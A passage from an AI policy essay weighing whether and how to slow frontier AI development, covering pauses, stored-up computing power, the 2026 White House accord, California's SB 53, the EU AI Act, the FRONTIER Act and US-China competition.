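On the other hand, some of the proposed rules would hurt the leaders most. A compulsory wait after a large jump in capability would burden the company making the jump more than one copying it a few months later. It would be odd for a company that only wanted to protect its position to support such a rule. If a race with fewer competitors is safer, as most of the formal models imply, the rules may work partly by keeping some companies out. People who support the rules for that reason should say so, because they are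 also accepting a more concentrated industry.

Sacks replied to the September essay as well, and ModelTalk discusses his reply, including whether product liability already gives companies enough reason to be careful and how far a long pause would set back cures for cancer. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and he doesn't think a company should escape liability merely because it followed the rules. Liability applies after the harm, which is too late if the harm is a catastrophe. The argument against delay is harder to dismiss, since people will die of diseases that a faster AI industry might have helped to cure. Whether those deaths outweigh the danger depends on how much risk each month of delay removes, which nobody has measured.

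In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues look for measures that avoid these objections. They write for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and aren't sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They require that a measure neither put cautious labs at a disadvantage nor create a regulator that a few companies could misuse. Both conditions matter for claim C, because a rule that only careful labs obey makes careless followers relatively stronger, and a rule that the leaders control lets them set the pace indirectly.

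### Stored-up computing power

A slowdown might also make things worse by causing a larger jump later. Suppose the computing power available for a flagship model triples every year and a lab skips one year's training run. Its next model would use nine times as much computing power as its last one, instead of the lab taking two threefold steps. The lab would reach the same size of model on the same date, but nobody would have had the chance to learn from the model in between.

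But chips are only part of what makes a better model. Labs also learn by training models and seeing what goes wrong, and they can't gain that experience during a pause. Researchers can use the pause to study existing models, which Amodei considers the main benefit of slowing down.

The objection is strongest against a pause that ends on a fixed date and weakest against a safety threshold, because a lab with many unused chips would still have to show that its model was safe before going past the threshold. Fist and colleagues propose another option, in which companies would move resources to safer research and to spreading the benefits of existing models once automated research crossed a dangerous threshold. This would keep the chips in use, though a company that broke the rules could quickly switch them back.

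### What the rules ask of followers

If a law made every developer careful enough, it would matter much less which company was in front. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful systems, rather than particular models or uses. Systems now combine several models with other software, and a threshold based on the computing power used for one model soon goes out of date. Rules for the whole company could also cover what it does with models it never releases. The weakness is that a small company might catch up with the frontier before it was large enough for the rules to apply.

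The existing rules reach followers to very different degrees:

| Rule | Followers it reaches | Can officials use it to hold back a model? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Meta and xAI | No |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly those with large training runs and over $500 million in revenue | Not directly |
| EU AI Act | Anyone offering a very capable model in the EU | Yes, from the EU market |

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an independent evaluator and put a board committee in charge of oversight. They also agreed to make sure their models don't hack other systems in unintended ways. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6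 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

This is more than Meta and xAI had promised before, and xAI's signature is notable given its record. But the accord provides no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own evaluator. It is also voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and no Chinese or European developer has joined. The signatories did accept that turning these steps into law might later make sense, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

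California's SB 53 legally requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. But a company can obey the law by writing an undemanding framework and following it, and neither state sets a maximum level of catastrophic risk. The laws make it easier to spot carelessness among developers who enter the field later, but don't necessarily make those developers more careful.

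The EU's AI Act goes further. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce the large-scale risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply to foreign companies and to open-weight models at this level, and the European Commission can fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model from the EU market. But withdrawing a model does little once people have copied its weights. The Act may also not cover a developer that uses a model only for its own research outside Europe, which is how a lab would use one model to build the next.

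In Congress, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would turn much of the state approach into federal law and add an emergency power to shut systems down. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz lists several concerns from a first look at the bill. It doesn't require reducing catastrophic risk below a set level, it permanently overrides state laws, and only one Commerce Department official could enforce it, so no state could step in if that official did nothing. Amodei instead wants a federal minimum that states can exceed.

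A law can replace some of the trust we now place in companies, but we would then have to trust the regulator more. That is a practical worry, since the White House reportedly ousted CAISI's leaders. Honest work inside the companies would also still be necessary. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write a rule for risk reports that would stop xAI, Meta or even Anthropic from complying with a misleading report. Tests by outsiders with access to the model are harder to fake, so the details of that access matter a great deal.

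### Washington and Beijing

Trump opposes both pacing and binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms Trump offered the companies in September: press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves.

Congress may be more willing to act. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November 2026 elections. If they all supported an AI bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republicans in the House. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow development, but he thinks a bill that could survive a veto might have to be too weak to be much use.

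He thinks narrower measures could pass, such as a requirement that companies protect their models against theft by China before they train more powerful ones. This would slow any lab with poor security, and politicians could support it out of fear of China. It would also make a lead more valuable, because a follower couldn't catch up by stealing the leader's models.

Amodei relies on such measures to make an American slowdown possible. Along with limits at home, he wants stricter export controls on chips, limits on China's remote access to data centres, and protection against rivals that train on American models' answers. He hopes to gain a year or two for safety research, but he puts the American lead over China at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. An American pause of a year or two would use up that whole lead unless the controls widened it or China slowed down too.

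Mowshowitz thinks America's position is stronger than this suggests, because catching up with the frontier is easier than pushing it much further. If he is right, a Chinese developer that caught up might advance slowly from there, which would give the United States time to respond. But the world's leading model might then have open weights and few safeguards.

Beijing has not committed itself to slowing down, and its safety framework imposes no duties based on a model's capability. ModelTalk describes Z.ai and Moonshot as still "turning the crank". In September the White House announced an incident hotline with China, and Amodei welcomed it. A hotline can reduce panic after an accident, but it doesn't let either country see what the other is training. To see that, the two governments would need a way to inspect each other's data centres, or chips that could report how a developer was using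 them without revealing the developer's secrets. Fist and colleagues want the United States to pay for research on such tools now, before anyone has agreed to use them.
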